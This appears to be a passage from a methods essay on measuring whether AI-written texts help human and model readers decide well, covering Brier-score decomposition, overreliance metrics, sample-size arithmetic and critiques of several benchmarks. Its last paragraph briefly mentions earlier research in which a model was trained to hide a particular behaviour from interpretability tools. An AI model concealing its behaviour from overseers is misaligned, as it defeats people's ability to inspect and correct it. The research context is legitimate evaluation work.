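The human readers should include newcomers and experts. Newcomers have more to gain, but they are less able to notice a false claim. Experts may already know what the text contains, and a plausible detail could lead them to abandon a correct answer. Pooling the two groups' results could hide a loss in one group if the other gained.

Another group should be told that some of the texts argue for wrong answers. The warning has to be true, so the developers need to include such texts and show them to unwarned readers as well. If the texts contain evidence that readers can check, the warning should make people reject the misleading texts much more often and the sound ones only slightly more often. If rejections of both rise equally, readers were relying on trust.

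### Why one measure is not enough

The Brier score combines two properties that developers need to see separately. For a yes-or-no event, put identical forecasts into groups. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, all equal to $f_k$, and the event happens in a share $o_k$ of those cases. If $\bar o$ is the share over all cases, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o).$$

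The first term is zero for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. The last term depends only on the questions. In this example the event happens half the time, and readers give the higher and lower forecasts equally often.

| Text | Readers' forecasts | How often the event happens | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
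|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| A | 70% or 30% | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| B | 95% or 5% | 75% or 25% | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.228 |

Text A has the better Brier score, but text B gives readers more information, and its only fault is that it makes them overconfident. If text B's writer learned to tone down its claims so that readers forecast 75% and 25%, its score would fall to 0.188, better than text A's. A developer who saw only the total scores might discard the more useful writer.

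Measuring accuracy alone can miss overconfidence. In Hong and Roth's study, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw explanations, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Readers can also make poor decisions despite accurate forecasts, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk correctly but chooses the wrong treatment. Developers should therefore report both the payoff from readers' actual choices and the payoff they would have received by choosing the best action given their forecasts. If the second is much higher, the text informed readers but they chose badly.

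Two more measures show how readers use the text. They are based on a scheme by Schemmer and co-workers, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes. "Wrong advice followed" is the share of cases in which people abandon a correct first answer because of wrong advice. "Right advice ignored" is the share in which they keep a wrong first answer despite correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a common measure, the share of first answers that people change to match the advice, doesn't show whether they were right to change them.

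Suppose two groups of readers each face 100 yes-or-no questions. In both groups, the first answer is right and the advice is wrong on 15 questions, and the reverse is true on 30. The first answer and the advice agree on the other 55, and are both right on 45 of those.

| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 3 of 15 (20%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Right advice ignored | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
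| Final accuracy | 69% | 69% |

The first group is too cautious but can tell good advice from bad to some extent. The second group follows bad advice more readily than good, and its accuracy would fall quickly if the model got worse. When a text doesn't explicitly recommend an answer, as with HD-RL's lists, the developers can ask separate people which answer the text seems to favour and treat that as the advice.

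The evaluation should report all these measures separately for question types the writer never trained on. If readers do worse on those questions than the no-text arm does, the text has harmed them.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose the developers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 55% to 60%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two accuracies, each arm needs

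$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7.85\times\frac{0.2475+0.24}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}530$$

independent decisions. A rise from 55% to 65% would need only about 370. If the developers compare the trained text with all three other reader arms and divide the 5% level among the comparisons, the 1,530 becomes about 2,040.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is $\rho$, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 11 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.5, and each arm needs about 2,300 decisions from 209 people.

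HD-RL's results suggest that the real factor can be larger. Its 2,488 decisions gave an interval of 60.4% to 66.8%, which allows for differences between people and between posts. If the decisions had been independent, the interval would have been about 61.8% to 65.6%. The variance was nearly three times as large as it would have been with independent decisions, so the 2,488 decisions gave about as much information as 870 independent ones. With the same increase in variance, detecting the five-point rise would take about 4,400 decisions per arm, or 400 people making 11 each. This estimate is slightly high, because differences in difficulty between posts partly cancel when every arm uses the same posts.

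Adding people can't make up for too few questions. If the benefit of the trained text varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average benefit estimated from 50 questions has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many people take part. Detecting an average benefit of five points with 80% power would take at least 125 questions.

Comparing benefits between groups is even harder. To learn whether experts gain five points less than newcomers, the developers must compare two differences, which roughly doubles the number of decisions needed in each arm for each group. With few experts available, the developers may be able to detect only a large difference between the groups.

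### A trading test with no baseline

Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, evaluated market reports by how well people and language models traded after reading them. Three experienced investors and three language models read morning summaries and closing reports on the Taiwanese stock market, written by journalists or GPT-4o. They then chose which stocks to buy or sell, using no other information. A purchase counted as correct if the price rose by more than 0.55% by the next close or opening, and a sale if it fell by more than 0.50%.

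Given only the morning summaries, the investors were right on 34% to 49% of their trades and the models on 39% to 48%. The researchers conclude that neither group consistently beat random trading. But random trades would be right less than half the time, because a small price movement counts as wrong whichever way the trader bet. If 30% of stocks rose enough to count and 30% fell enough, random trades would be right 30% of the time, and 45% would be well above chance. The paper's tables give no score for random trades, so readers can't check the conclusion. They also give no results for the teams of people and models that, according to the abstract, did better than either alone.

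The human sample was very small. Of the three investors who used closing reports, one was 42% accurate with the journalists' version and 75% accurate with one of the GPT-4o versions, while the other two did about equally well with both. The investors averaged fewer than four trades per closing report, so 30 days would give fewer than 120 trades each per version. That implies a standard error of nearly 5 points if the trades were independent, and the actual error is probably larger because stocks tend to move together.

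Because participants chose their own trades, a text could also raise accuracy by leading them to trade only in the easiest cases. A better test would have everyone forecast the same 20 stocks each day, with one group seeing no report. The payoff should be the return on the trades, because a trader who gains 1% on six trades out of ten and loses 2% on the other four is right 60% of the time but loses money overall.

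### Testing whether explanations predict a model

*ALMANACS*, an older benchmark by Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), has a stronger design. It measures whether explanations of one model's answers help another model predict its answers to new questions. The questions are yes-or-no dilemmas on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and power-seeking. Most have no objectively correct answer, because otherwise the predictor could do well just by solving them.

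The researchers built the questions from templates with five blanks and reserved some of the phrases that fill the blanks for the test set, so the predictor, GPT-4, had to apply explanations to unfamiliar cases. GPT-4 was given ten answered questions from the same template, with or without explanations, then predicted the probability that the answer to a new question was "yes". It was never given an explanation of the answer it had to predict, because that explanation could have revealed the answer.

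None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped the predictor. For one of the two small models tested, the predictor's average error, measured as KL divergence, was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. On questions about situational awareness, the second model's own explanations more than doubled the predictor's error, from 0.12 to 0.27.

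A null result like this could mean that the predictor was unable to use any explanation. To check, Mills and colleagues replaced the model with a simple formula whose workings they knew. A rough description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. A test of a trained writer could include a similar check by also giving readers texts from an expert who knows the answers and the evidence. If even those texts don't help, the questions or the readers are unsuitable, and the trained text's failure to help shows very little about the writer.

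Newer models' explanations do better, at least in an easier test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The test design may explain part of the difference from the 2023 result, because these predictors read an explanation of a nearly identical case and had no set of ten answers to learn from.

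Despite the average gain, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, saying that it wouldn't take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. Tests of trained writers should also count how often nearly every reader is wrong after reading a text, and compare that with how often it happens in the no-text arm.

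In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity than with the conversation alone.

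The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. Tools that help on constructed cases may therefore not help on natural ones, which is a good reason to take a writer's test questions from those its intended readers actually ask.
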